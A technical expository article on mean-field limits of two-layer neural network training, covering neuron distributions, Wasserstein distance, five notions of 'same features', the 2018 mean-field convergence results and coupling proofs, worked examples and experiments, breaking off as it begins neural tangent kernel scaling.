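# Mean-field limits of neural network training and what they predict about learned features

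## Neurons, distributions and what counts as the same features

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, arranged in layers of simple units called neurons. Training starts from random parameter values and changes them in small steps that bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. The theory of mean-field limits describes this process when a layer has very many neurons. Its name and much of its method come from statistical physics, where the density of a gas follows a fairly simple law even though nobody can track the individual particles. A wide network likewise has a density of neurons, and in 2018 mathematicians showed that this density follows a deterministic equation during training.

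If the equation is deterministic, the random initialization should matter less as the network grows. Two wide networks that start from different random values should develop nearly the same population of neurons, and so the same features (the quantities that hidden neurons compute from the input). Testing this prediction requires a definition of "the same", and several reasonable definitions give different results.

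### The network and its training

The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer, or a two-layer network if one counts the layers of weights. For an input x, a list of d numbers, its output is

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ s(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), with i running from 1 to N.

Here N is the width. Neuron i forms a weighted sum of the inputs with weights wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function s, the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output weight aᵢ sets how much the neuron contributes to f. Each neuron has d + 2 parameters, θᵢ = (aᵢ, wᵢ, bᵢ), so it corresponds to a point in (d + 2)-dimensional space.

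Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, one of the papers that opened the subject, worked with this network and the squared loss, (y − f(x))² for an example with input x and desired output y. The average of this loss over everything the source of the data could produce is the population risk. The average over the examples actually at hand is the empirical risk. Stochastic gradient descent takes one example at a time and changes every neuron by

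2η (y − f(x)) ∇[aᵢ s(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)],

where η is the step size and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the neuron's own parameters. The factor y − f(x), the network's present error, is the same for all neurons. It is also the only way in which one neuron affects another: a neuron "feels" the rest of the layer through their average output and through nothing else. This is what makes a mean-field description possible.

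The 1/N in front of the sum scales down each neuron's contribution to the output, and it scales down the derivative of the loss with respect to that neuron's parameters by the same factor. The update above omits this factor, which is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by N. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning*, writes the factor explicitly and treats it as a convention. The 1/N in the output and the N in the learning rate together make up mean-field scaling, under which the amount each neuron moves does not shrink as N grows. Other powers of N lead to different regimes, such as the lazy regime, in which the hidden features stay close to their initial values.

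Random initialization draws the parameters of each of the N neurons independently from one distribution ρ₀, often a Gaussian. A second initialization makes N new draws from the same ρ₀.

### From a list of neurons to a distribution

Because f is a sum over neurons, it does not depend on their order. Swapping neuron 3 with neuron 8, along with all their weights, leaves f unchanged, and a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings that compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a 2025 survey, defines a symmetry more generally as a transformation g of the parameters θ such that f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every θ and every input x. Gradient descent also preserves the reordering, because each neuron's step depends on its own parameters and on the shared error. Shuffling the neurons before training therefore shuffles the trained network in the same way and changes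 nothing else.

The number that a neuron bears therefore carries no information. One can drop it by recording the network as a probability distribution ρ that puts mass 1/N on each of the N points θᵢ, the network's empirical distribution. The output becomes an average over that distribution,

f(x) = ∫ a s(w·x + b) dρ(a, w, b),

and so does the risk. Mei and colleagues multiplied out the square and obtained

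R = E[y²] + (2/N) Σᵢ V(θᵢ) + (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ U(θᵢ, θⱼ).

The term V(θᵢ) is minus the average product of the desired output and the neuron's contribution, so it is low for a neuron that correlates with the target. U(θᵢ, θⱼ) is the average product of two neurons' contributions, so it penalises neurons whose contributions duplicate each other. In physical terms, V is like an external field and U is like a force between pairs of particles. Both sums are averages over ρ, and the formula still makes sense if ρ is a smooth density, which represents a network with infinitely many neurons. Under mild assumptions, the lowest risk that N neurons can reach exceeds the lowest risk over all distributions by an amount of order 1/N.

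Describing a network by the distribution of its neurons also makes networks of different widths comparable. Duplicating every neuron doubles the width but leaves the distribution unchanged, and the 1/N factor in the output keeps the function the same too.

### How close two samples of neurons are

At the random start, the neuron distribution is a sample of N independent points from ρ₀, so the law of large numbers applies. The network's output at one fixed input is the average of N independent terms, so its variance is the variance of one term divided by N. This is the error formula of Monte Carlo integration. E, Ma and colleagues (2020) single it out in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* because the error shrinks as 1/√N regardless of the dimension. With 10,000 neurons, the output typically differs from its expected value by no more than about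 one per cent of the standard deviation of a single neuron's term, however many parameters a neuron has.

A statement about the whole distribution needs a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the mass of one distribution would have to travel to match the other. Measures such as total variation compare only the mass at exactly the same place, so they put two independent samples from a smooth density, which have no point in common, as far apart as any two distributions can be. The 2-Wasserstein distance, W₂, is the square root of the smallest average squared distance travelled, over all plans for moving the mass of one distribution onto the other. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) develops the modern theory from a problem that Gaspard Monge posed in 1781, how to move a pile of sand into a ditch with the least effort.

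Suppose that each neuron has just one parameter. One network has neurons at 0 and 4, and another has neurons at 5 and 1, listed in that order. Moving 0 to 5 and 4 to 1 gives a mean squared distance of (25 + 9)/2 = 17, while moving 0 to 1 and 4 to 5 gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The second plan minimizes the mean squared distance, so W₂ = √1 = 1. Chewi and colleagues derive from the geometry of transport plans that, for two networks of equal width, some one-to-one matching of neurons always minimizes this quantity. W₂ is then the root-mean-square distance between matched neurons. It also depends on how many neurons are at each position. If one network has three neurons at 0 and one at 4, and another has two at each position, a quarter of the mass must move a distance of 4, which gives W₂ = √(16/4) = 2.

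If ρ₀ lies inside a unit cube, the expected distance between it and a sample of N neurons falls as N^(−1/2) in one dimension and as N^(−1/D) in D dimensions once D is at least three. These rates are for W₁, the version that averages the distance itself without squaring, and no better rate holds in general. With eight input numbers, a neuron has ten parameters, so halving this distance takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many neurons, whereas halving the error of one output takes four times as many. Two wide networks can therefore compute nearly the same function while the raw distance between their neurons is still large, even when both are samples of one distribution. A sensible test compares the distance between two trained networks with the distance between two fresh samples of the same size, rather than with zero.

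### Five ways to have the same features

Two trained networks may agree in any of these senses:

1. Neuron by neuron in the given order: neuron i of one has the same parameters as neuron i of the other, for every i.
2. Neuron by neuron after reordering: some one-to-one matching pairs each neuron with an equal partner.
3. The same neuron distribution: each region of parameter space holds the same fraction of the neurons.
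4. The same feature kernel: for every pair of inputs x and x′ under consideration, the average over neurons of s(w·x + b) s(w·x′ + b) is the same. The feature kernel is the table of these averages, that is, of inner products between the hidden activations of two inputs.
5. The same function: f(x) is the same for every input.

Small ReLU networks without the constants bᵢ are enough to distinguish these. Network A has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and four neurons. One neuron responds to positive x₁ and has output weight +1, one responds to negative x₁ and has output weight −1, and another pair does the same for x₂. A number equals its positive part minus its negative part, so the network computes (x₁ + x₂)/4.

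Swapping the two neurons that read x₁ makes the first neuron respond to negative values instead of positive ones. The neurons then no longer agree when compared in the given order, but nothing else changes. Networks trained from independent random starts normally differ in this way, because chance determines which neuron takes on which role. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, point out that the neurons are statistically equivalent at the start, and that single neurons may later specialise without the network losing its symmetry under reordering.

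Writing each neuron of A twice gives an eight-neuron network with the same neuron distribution, a quarter of the mass on each of four points, but its eight neurons can't be matched one-to-one with A's four. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, a 2026 paper, allows for this kind of case by defining functional equivalence across different architectures as well as within one. When two networks have the same width, their neuron distributions are equal exactly when their neurons can be matched one-to-one with identical partners. This equivalence fails when the distributions are only approximately equal, as is always the case in practice. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, if 999 match their partners exactly and the other is 10 units from its partner, W₂ is only √(100/1000) ≈ 0.32. The distributions are close, but one feature, perhaps a rare and interesting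 one, has no counterpart.

Two networks with different neurons can have the same feature kernel on a given set of inputs. Take two networks of three ReLU neurons and the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Network C has input weights (3, 2), (0, 1) and (0, 1), and network D has (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 1). On the first input, the neurons of C output 3, 0, 0 and those of D output 1, 2, 2. On the second, both networks output 2, 1, 1. The averages of the products are the same for both networks: 3 for the first input with itself, 2 for the second with itself and 2 for the pair. Their kernels therefore agree, although two neurons in C output zero on the first input and none in D do. This agreement depends on the chosen inputs. On a third input, (1, −1), the diagonal entry is 1/3 for C and 2/3 for D.

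An equal kernel does not guarantee an equal function either, because the kernel leaves out the output weights. With all output weights equal to one, C returns 1 on the first input and D returns 5/3. An equal kernel does guarantee that either network can reproduce the other's outputs on these inputs if only its output weights are changed. With the weights 5/3, 1/3 and 1/3, D reproduces both outputs of C, and the sum of the squared weights is 3 for both networks. Of the five senses, agreement in order implies agreement after reordering, which implies equal distributions, which in turn imply both an equal kernel and an equal function. Neither of the last two implies the other.

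Two networks can compute the same function without having matching kernels. Replace A by a network B with four neurons that all read the sum x₁ + x₂. Two respond when the sum is positive, with output weight +1/2 each, and two when it is negative, with output weight −1/2 each. B also computes (x₁ + x₂)/4 for every input, but on the input (1, −1) all of its neurons are inactive, while two of A's are active. A detects x₁ and x₂ separately, while B detects only their sum, and testing the outputs would not reveal this difference. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, a 2026 paper on such cases, distinguishes the symmetries that exist only because a network has more neurons than it needs, and notes that some of them depend on algebraic symmetries of the activation function, as this one does.

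The mean-field limit predicts the distribution of neurons but not their order, and its predictions about kernels and functions follow from that distribution. Evidence that two runs compute the same function is therefore weak evidence for the theory, since many neuron distributions give the same function. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and constant by any positive number c and dividing its output weight by c leaves the function unchanged. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper on comparing networks, treats this rescaling, together with reordering, as an ambiguity to remove before any comparison. With an activation function such as tanh, flipping the sign of all of a neuron's weights also leaves the function unchanged. The objection that the neuron distribution is too detailed is fair when comparing finished networks, but less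 so for a theory of training, because the gradient on the incoming weights is proportional to the output weight. Two neurons that contribute the same to f, one with a large output weight and one with a small one, will therefore move differently at the next step.

### Infinite networks before 2018

Radford Neal studied infinitely wide networks in the 1990s as part of a Bayesian approach, which puts a probability distribution on the weights before seeing any data. Neal (2022) recounts the main result in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*. If the weights are independent Gaussians and the output weights shrink as 1/√N, where N is the number of hidden units, the central limit theorem makes the outputs at any set of inputs jointly Gaussian as N grows. The random network becomes a Gaussian process, a random function completely described by its mean and covariance. Neal's proof did not supply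 the covariance. Williams calculated it for certain activation functions and weight distributions in *Computing with infinite networks* (1996), which made it possible to make predictions with an infinite network without building any network.

This Gaussian limit differs from the mean-field limit in two ways. First, under 1/√N scaling the initial output remains random at any width, so two random starts give two different functions, whereas under 1/N scaling the randomness averages out. Second, the Gaussian limit does not represent learned features, because the output weights go to zero and the hidden units become, in Neal's words, "individually of no importance". Neal proposed drawing the output weights from heavy-tailed distributions, such as the Cauchy distribution, so that a few neurons keep a noticeable influence at any width and can represent "hidden features". Lee, Ayed and colleagues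 (2022) extended that idea to deep networks, where the limit can be a mixture of Gaussian processes and some neurons again keep a contribution that does not vanish. Mean-field scaling makes each neuron's share even smaller, 1/N, and places the features in the population of neurons. If the output weights average zero at the start, so does the output, and the network can produce a sizeable output only if many neurons shift together.

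The other forerunner, on optimisation, is *Convex Neural Networks* (2005), in which Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues considered a network that contains every possible hidden neuron, so that only the output weights have to be learned. The prediction is then linear in those weights. If the loss and the penalty on the weights are both convex, the whole problem is convex, and every local minimum is also a global one. For the hinge loss, a standard loss for classification, and a penalty on the absolute size of the output weights, they showed that some optimal solution uses at most n + 1 neurons for n training examples. Their algorithm inserts one neuron at a time, but finding the best neuron to insert is NP-hard as the input dimension grows. They were prompted by a conjecture, "based on anecdotal experience", that the average error of large networks hardly depends on the random initialisation, but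 they neither proved nor disproved it.

For a convex loss, the risk is convex in the distribution of neurons, which can be seen by pooling the neurons of two networks of width N into one network of width 2N. The pooled network's output is the average of the two outputs, so its risk is at most the average of the two risks. Mei and colleagues credit this observation to earlier literature and explain why it does not determine what training does. First, convexity constrains the function more than the features. Networks A and B above have different neuron distributions but the same risk on every data set, as does any pool of the two, so if one of them is optimal, all of these distributions are. Second, gradient descent moves each neuron along a continuous path and does not pool networks or insert neurons. While the neurons occupy two separate regions, the fraction in each region cannot change,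 even if a different division would lower the risk.

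## 2018: training as the motion of a distribution of neurons

Gradient descent moves every neuron along a continuous path, so a theory of training needs a law of motion for the whole distribution of neurons. Four groups derived the same law in the spring of 2018. Mei and colleagues posted their derivation first. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, treated the neurons as interacting physical particles. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, used the theory of stochastic processes. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, wanted a general method for minimizing convex functions of a distribution, with neural networks as one application.

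### The velocity of one neuron

Write φ(x; θ) = a s(w·x + b) for the contribution of a neuron with parameters θ = (a, w, b). The two potentials in the risk are then

V(θ) = −E[y φ(x; θ)] and U(θ, θ′) = E[φ(x; θ) φ(x; θ′)],

where E averages over the data. The risk is E[y²] plus twice the average of V over the neurons plus the average of U over all pairs of neurons.

To find out how training moves neuron i, differentiate this sum with respect to θᵢ. The neuron enters the V term once. It enters the U term both as the first and as the second member of a pair, and because U is symmetric these two contributions are equal. The gradient is therefore

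(2/N) ∇V(θᵢ) + (2/N²) Σⱼ ∇U(θᵢ, θⱼ),

where ∇U differentiates with respect to the first argument. Mean-field scaling multiplies the step by N. This removes one factor of 1/N from each term and leaves the velocity

dθᵢ/dt = −2 ∇Ψ(θᵢ; ρ), with Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) dρ(θ′).

Time t is the number of training steps multiplied by the step size. Substituting the definitions of V and U gives Ψ(θ; ρ) = E[(f(x) − y) φ(x; θ)]. Each neuron moves downhill on Ψ, so its contribution comes to correlate more strongly with y − f(x), the part of the target that the network still misses. All N neurons follow the same function Ψ, which changes as they move because f changes.

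Stochastic gradient descent replaces the average over the data with a single example, so individual steps scatter around this velocity. If the step size is small, a neuron takes many steps before it moves noticeably, and most of the scatter cancels.

### An equation for the density

The velocity formula still refers to neurons by number. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden remove the numbers with a standard device from the theory of particle systems. Take any smooth function χ of a neuron's parameters, for example the square of its output weight, and follow its average over the layer. By the chain rule,

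d/dt (1/N) Σᵢ χ(θᵢ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇χ(θᵢ) · dθᵢ/dt = −2 ∫ ∇χ(θ) · ∇Ψ(θ; ρₜ) dρₜ(θ).

The right-hand side depends on the neurons only through their distribution ρₜ. Since this holds for every χ, it determines how ρₜ moves. If ρₜ has a smooth density, integration by parts turns the statement into a partial differential equation,

∂ρₜ/∂t = 2 ∇·(ρₜ ∇Ψ(θ; ρₜ)).

This is a continuity equation, like those that describe fluids. The mass in a small region of parameter space changes by the inflow minus the outflow, so mass cannot vanish or jump from one place to another. Unlike in the simplest fluid equations, the velocity at each point depends on the whole density, through Ψ.

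The derivation did not assume that N is large. If training uses exact gradients and infinitely small steps, the equation in its χ form holds for a network of ten neurons as well as for an infinite one. As Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden point out, the finite and infinite networks obey the same equation and differ only in their starting points. The finite network starts from N random points, and the infinite one starts from the smooth distribution ρ₀ from which those points were drawn. The mathematical problem is therefore to prove stability, meaning that two solutions that start close together stay close.

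The limiting equation also determines the path of each neuron. Once ρₜ is known for all times, the landscape Ψ is a fixed function of position and time, so a neuron that starts at θ has a definite position Θₜ(θ) at time t. Drawing θ from ρ₀ and moving it to Θₜ(θ) gives a sample from ρₜ. In an infinitely wide network, the only randomness in the features a neuron learns therefore comes from its own initial parameters.

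One can also follow the output instead of the neurons. The same substitution gives

∂fₜ(x)/∂t = −2 E[Mₜ(x, x′) (fₜ(x′) − y′)], with Mₜ(x, x′) = ∫ ∇φ(x; θ) · ∇φ(x′; θ) dρₜ(θ),

where the expectation runs over examples (x′, y′). The kernel Mₜ determines how strongly an error at x′ changes the output at x. It depends on ρₜ, so it changes during training as the neurons move.

### Steepest descent over distributions

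All four papers identify the continuity equation as a Wasserstein gradient flow, that is, as steepest descent of the risk when the cost of changing a distribution is the distance its mass must travel. Over a short time τ, the new distribution approximately minimizes

R(ρ) + W₂(ρ, ρₜ)²/(2τ)

over all distributions ρ, where R(ρ) is the risk of a network with neuron distribution ρ. Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto introduced this scheme in 1998 for equations of diffusion. The second term penalizes transport, and the penalty becomes stiffer as τ shrinks.

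With N neurons the claim takes two lines to check. For very small moves, the cheapest transport plan sends each neuron to its own new position θᵢ′, so W₂² is (1/N) Σᵢ |θᵢ′ − θᵢ|². Setting the derivative of the whole expression with respect to θᵢ′ to zero gives

(2/N) ∇Ψ(θᵢ; ρₜ) + (θᵢ′ − θᵢ)/(Nτ) ≈ 0, and hence θᵢ′ ≈ θᵢ − 2τ ∇Ψ(θᵢ; ρₜ),

which is the gradient step derived above. The factors 1/N cancel, which is why the rule has the same form at every width.

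The flow can change ρ only by moving neurons, so it cannot fully exploit the convexity of the risk in ρ. The risk falls at the rate 4 ∫ |∇Ψ|² dρₜ along the flow, so it never rises. It stops falling once every neuron sits where ∇Ψ is zero, and such a state need not be a minimum. Chizat and Bach gave conditions under which a flow that converges reaches a global minimum.

### What each group proved

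The four results differ in the training rule, in the conditions on the network and in whether they come with a rate.

Mei and colleagues analysed stochastic gradient descent that uses each example only once, so that training lowers the population risk directly. They assumed that the labels and each neuron's contribution φ are bounded, that the gradient of φ rarely takes large values, and that the gradients of V and U are bounded and Lipschitz continuous. Under these assumptions, they obtained an explicit error bound for finite width and finite step size. Because φ must be bounded, the result does not cover networks whose output weights can grow arbitrarily large during training, which excludes the usual two-layer network with both layers trained.

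Sirignano and Spiliopoulos allowed such output weights. They assumed only that the activation function is bounded and twice continuously differentiable, that the fourth moments of the data are finite, and that the initial weights are not too widely spread. They did not require the network's gradients to be bounded or globally Lipschitz. They kept the learning rate constant and let the number of steps grow in proportion to N. Each neuron then takes order N steps of order 1/N, so its total movement is the same as under the scaling above. Their proof first shows that the parameters stay bounded on average, so some subsequence of ever wider networks must have a limit. It then shows that any such limit solves the continuity equation and that this equation has only one solution for a given initial distribution, so the whole sequence must converge to that solution. The proof gives no convergence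 rate, so it does not establish how wide a network has to be for the limit to describe it well.

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden calculated more than the others did, but less rigorously. Besides the limit, they derived the size of the random fluctuations around it. At any fixed time, the output of a network with N neurons deviates from the limiting output by an amount of order 1/√N. They also worked out how batch size should grow with width so that noise from the examples does not dominate. They chose to rely on "formal asymptotic arguments" and said they were confident that rigorous proofs were achievable. They tested their results by training networks to reproduce the energy function of a model from the physics of disordered magnets, in up to 25 dimensions, and the error shrank with width as they had calculated.

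Chizat and Bach's setting is the most general. Their loss can be any smooth convex function of the output, with an optional penalty that need not be differentiable. They proved that if the initial neuron distributions converge to ρ₀ in Wasserstein distance, the trained distributions converge to the unique Wasserstein gradient flow that starts at ρ₀, whether the initial neurons are random or placed by hand. The theorem is a stability result for idealized training, with exact gradients and continuous time, and it also gives no convergence rate. They treated it mainly as a step towards their result on global minima and referred readers to the other three papers for quantitative statements.

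None of the four papers proved a rate for the network a practitioner would most likely have used in 2018, a ReLU layer with trainable output weights under stochastic gradient descent.

### The error bound and the coupling argument

The bound of Mei and colleagues applies to the average over the neurons of any function h whose values lie between −1 and 1 and which changes no faster than its argument. Let ε be the step size, D the number of parameters per neuron and T the total training time. With probability at least 1 − exp(−z²), at every step up to time T,

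|(1/N) Σᵢ h(θᵢ) − ∫ h dρₜ| ≤ C e^(CT) · √max(1/N, ε) · [√(D + log(N/ε)) + z].

The same bound holds for the difference between the risk of the finite network and that of the limit. Its factors have separate origins:

- √max(1/N, ε) combines the error from having only N neurons with the error from taking finite, noisy steps. Widening the network helps only until 1/N falls below ε. After that the step size has to shrink as well.
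- √(D + log(N/ε)) reflects the number of directions in which a neuron can err, and a logarithmic price for controlling all neurons at all steps at once. It makes the bound useful only if N is much larger than D and ε much smaller than 1/D.
- z sets the confidence. For z = 2 the bound fails with probability at most 2 per cent.
- C depends only on the constants in the assumptions, and not on N, D, ε or T.
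- e^(CT) is the growth of the error during training.

The exponential loosens the bound far more than the other factors do. If C were 1, extending training from T = 1 to T = 5 would multiply the bound by e⁴ ≈ 55, and keeping the bound unchanged would take about 3,000 times as many neurons and a correspondingly smaller step size.

The proof adapts an argument probabilists had developed for interacting particles. It pairs each neuron with an imaginary twin that has the same initial parameters. The real neuron moves on the landscape created by the N actual neurons, while its twin moves on the limiting landscape Ψ(θ; ρₜ). The limiting landscape is deterministic, so a twin's path depends only on its own starting point. Since the twins start independent, they are N independent draws from ρₜ at time t.

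It remains to bound the distance between neurons and twins. Three sources of error drive them apart from outside. Discrete steps miss some of the change in the landscape, which contributes an error of order ε. Single examples make the steps noisy, and because the noise has zero mean it accumulates only like √ε. The force on a neuron is an average over N others, and even N perfect twins would reproduce the limiting force only up to an error of about √(D/N). On top of this, the error feeds on itself. A neuron that has strayed from its twin stands at a different point of the landscape and also exerts a slightly wrong force on all the others. By the Lipschitz assumption, this effect is at most proportional to the largest gap so far. If Δ(t) is the largest gap between any neuron and its twin up to time t, and q(t) collects the outside errors, the result is

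Δ(t) ≤ K ∫₀ᵗ Δ(s) ds + q(t).

A quantity whose growth rate is at most proportional to its size grows at most exponentially. Grönwall's inequality makes this precise and bounds Δ(t) by K e^(Kt) times the outside errors, which leads to the theorem.

Mathematicians call the result propagation of chaos. "Chaos" here means the near-independence of the neurons, which training preserves from the random start, and is unrelated to chaotic dynamics. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos state the result as a separate theorem. As N grows, the joint distribution of any fixed number of trained neurons, say five, approaches that of the same number of independent draws from ρₜ.

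Mei and colleagues did not expect to avoid the exponential under assumptions as general as theirs, because these allow unstable dynamics. Two neurons on opposite sides of a ridge of Ψ, a small distance δ apart, roll away from each other, and their distance grows like δe^(ct) for some positive c. The dependence on dimension turned out to be an artefact of the proof. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, separated the error due to width from the error due to step size and showed that, for the risk, the width part is of order √(log N/N) with no factor of D. Only the step size still has to be small compared with 1/D. They also allowed trainable output weights, though the error bound then grows faster with time, as exp(KT³), and they still needed a bounded activation function, which excludes the ReLU.

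Researchers have since continued to study how the finite-width deviation grows with training time. Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, note that the Grönwall estimate is limited to short training times, whereas networks in high dimension may need a long time just to leave the neighbourhood of a saddle point. They prove a bound that holds for all times if the limiting loss falls fast enough. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) still describes control of the deviation as "a major obstacle".

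### Two random starts

If two networks of width N are trained from independent random starts, with the same ρ₀, data source and step sizes, each network stays close to its own set of twins, and both sets of twins are independent samples from the same deterministic ρₜ. Up to the error in the bound, the two trained networks are therefore independent samples from one distribution. Their raw Wasserstein distance can still be large, as it can for any two independent samples when D is large, but the averages of h over the two networks differ by at most twice the bound. This holds at every time up to T, whether or not training has converged, and even though the two runs see different examples.

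The coupling proof bounds the largest gap between a neuron and its twin, so it covers even neurons with unusual features. But it doesn't guarantee that an unusual feature is present in both networks. If a region of parameter space holds one thousandth of the mass of ρₜ, the number of neurons in that region in a network of 1,000 is approximately Poisson with mean 1, and the region is empty in about 37 per cent of random starts. With 10,000 neurons the mean is 10, and the region is empty in fewer than one start in 20,000. In the infinite-width limit, every feature with positive mass appears in its exact proportion, but at finite width rare features can be missing by chance.

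### An example solved by hand

The simplest case with moving neurons has a single input x with mean zero and variance 1, neurons that output θᵢx, and the target y = 2x. The network computes f(x) = mx, where m is the average of the θᵢ. The potentials are V(θ) = −2θ and U(θ, θ′) = θθ′, so the risk is (2 − m)² and

Ψ(θ; ρ) = −2θ + mθ = (m − 2)θ.

This landscape is a straight slope, so every neuron moves down it at the same velocity, 2(2 − m). The average m therefore obeys dm/dt = 2(2 − m), and the remaining error 2 − m shrinks by the factor e^(−2t). If m₀ is the initial average, each neuron has moved by (2 − m₀)(1 − e^(−2t)) at time t and by 2 − m₀ in the end. The distribution of neurons shifts without changing its shape.

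In the limit of infinite width, a start from the normal distribution N(0, 1) has m₀ = 0 and ends as N(2, 1). A start from the uniform distribution on (−1, 1) also has m₀ = 0 and ends as the uniform distribution on (1, 3). Both networks compute exactly 2x. Their neurons differ, and so do their feature kernels: the kernel of two inputs x and x′ is xx′ times the average of θ², which is 4 + 1 = 5 for the normal start and 4 + 1/3 ≈ 4.33 for the uniform one. The mean-field equation thus predicts what a network learns only after one has specified ρ₀. Two random starts agree because they share an initial distribution, and the target alone would not make them agree. (Adding noise to training can remove this dependence on ρ₀.)

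At finite width, networks trained from different random starts compute the same function but have different neurons, so comparing only their outputs would not reveal any effect of the random start. If the initial parameters are drawn from N(0, 1), the trained neurons are θᵢ(0) − m₀ + 2, and their average is exactly 2 in every run. The average of θ² is 4 plus the sample variance of the initial parameters. It is close to 5 and varies between random starts with a standard deviation of about √(2/N), which is about 0.14 at N = 100 and 0.014 at N = 10,000.

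The same example illustrates the coupling argument. In the limit m₀ is zero, so a twin moves by 2(1 − e^(−2t)), and the gap between each neuron and its twin is |m₀|(1 − e^(−2t)). The gap never exceeds |m₀|, which is typically 0.1 for 100 neurons and 0.01 for 10,000. It levels off instead of growing exponentially because the slope of the landscape is the same everywhere and the shared error corrects itself. The trained neurons are not quite independent, since their average must equal 2, so if one lies above 2, the others on average lie slightly below. The correlation between any two is −1/(N − 1), or about −0.01 for 100 neurons and −0.0001 for 10,000, and it vanishes in the limit, as propagation of chaos requires.

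### Tests on trained networks

Mei and colleagues compared their equation with networks trained on artificial data simple enough to let them solve the equation numerically. In one experiment, the network must distinguish two classes of points in d = 40 dimensions. Both classes are Gaussian with mean zero, but one has standard deviation 1 + Δ in every direction and the other 1 − Δ. No flat boundary separates the classes, but a point's distance from the origin easily does. The network has N = 800 neurons, with no bias terms or trainable output weights. Each neuron outputs −2.5 when its weighted sum is below 0.5 and 7.5 when it is above 1.5, and the output rises linearly in between.

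The data and the Gaussian initial distribution look the same from every direction. The limiting ρₜ keeps this symmetry, so it is completely described by the distribution of a single number, the length r = |w| of a neuron's weight vector. This reduces the 40-dimensional equation to a one-dimensional one, but only in the limit, because no finite set of neurons looks the same from every direction. The reduced equation was solved by moving 400 points along the r axis, using the formulas for infinite input dimension, and pooling 100 such calculations.

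For Δ = 0.8, they ran stochastic gradient descent once, with a step size of one millionth, and drew histograms of the 800 lengths after 1,000, 4 million and 10 million steps. The histograms follow the calculated densities closely as the distribution moves and changes shape. For Δ = 0.2, the lengths stay bunched together, and following a single point is enough to predict the risk. This fits a separate calculation showing that, in 40 dimensions, giving all neurons the same length is optimal for Δ between about 0.03 and 0.42, but not at 0.8.

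The agreement is far better than the theorem guarantees. The run lasts until T = 10, and even with C = 1 and z = 2 the bound would be about 7,600, although the difference it bounds can't exceed 2. The agreement is this good partly because the experiment examines only the lengths of the weight vectors and not their directions. Eight hundred neurons give a good histogram of one number, but they are a very sparse sample of a 40-dimensional distribution. The experiment also compares one run with the limit, not two random starts with each other.

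In another experiment, the network must learn which inputs matter. The inputs have d = 320 dimensions, and the two classes differ in variance only within a 60-dimensional subspace. The network again has 800 neurons, this time ReLUs with trainable output weights and constants, all starting at 1. The initial weight vectors w point in random directions, so on average 60/320, or 19 per cent, of a vector's squared length lies in the relevant subspace. Symmetry reduces the limiting equation to four numbers per neuron: the output weight, the constant, and the lengths of the parts of w inside and outside the subspace.

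For three values of Δ, the risk of the trained network falls to a very small value, with long plateaus along the way. The reduced equation reproduces this curve, including the plateaus, as well as the neurons' average output weight, average constant and average length inside the relevant subspace. The match is good up to about a million steps. In further runs the discrepancy shrank when the relevant subspace was larger, as expected, since the calculation assumes infinitely many dimensions. This experiment is more informative about learned features than the other one, because it tracks how strongly the neurons respond to the relevant inputs. The theorem's assumptions exclude ReLUs with trainable output weights, so the equation describes more networks than the proof covers. In a variant of the 40-dimensional task, with 320 dimensions and a different activation function, the equation also predicted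 that training would fail from one initial scale and succeed from another.

No such reduction is possible with real data, so Sirignano and Spiliopoulos used a simpler check. They trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, which has 60,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, at widths of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000. They then drew histograms of the weights that connect the hidden layer to the output. The histograms for the three largest widths are nearly identical. Networks of different widths can't start from the same initial values, so this is also indirect evidence that the random start matters little. But the histograms show only the distribution of individual output weights, so two networks could have the same histogram even if their hidden neurons responded to quite different parts of the images.

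## 2018 to 2021: how the scaling with width decides whether features change

The mean-field results are all for networks whose output is divided by N. A few weeks after the four papers that introduced them, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler divided by √N instead and obtained a different limit in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). Dividing by √N keeps the initial output at order 1 at every width, as in Neal's Gaussian limit, and is closer to how practitioners initialize networks. But it also stops the hidden features from changing during training.

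### How far one neuron moves

Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ φ(x; θᵢ), and a learning rate that does not grow with width. Gradient descent then moves neuron i at the velocity

dθᵢ/dt = −(2/√N) E[(f(x) − y) ∇φ(x; θᵢ)].

Under mean-field scaling, the velocity is the same expression without the factor 1/√N. If the error and the gradient are of order 1, a neuron in a layer of 10,000 therefore moves a distance of order 0.01 with the factor and of order 1 without it.

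The output still changes by order 1 in both cases. Under the √N scaling, each neuron moves by order 1/√N, and its contribution to the output is divided by √N, so it changes the output by order 1/N. All the neurons respond to the same error, so these N changes add up to order 1. Jacot and colleagues remark that each hidden activation varies less as the width grows, while the collective variation remains significant.

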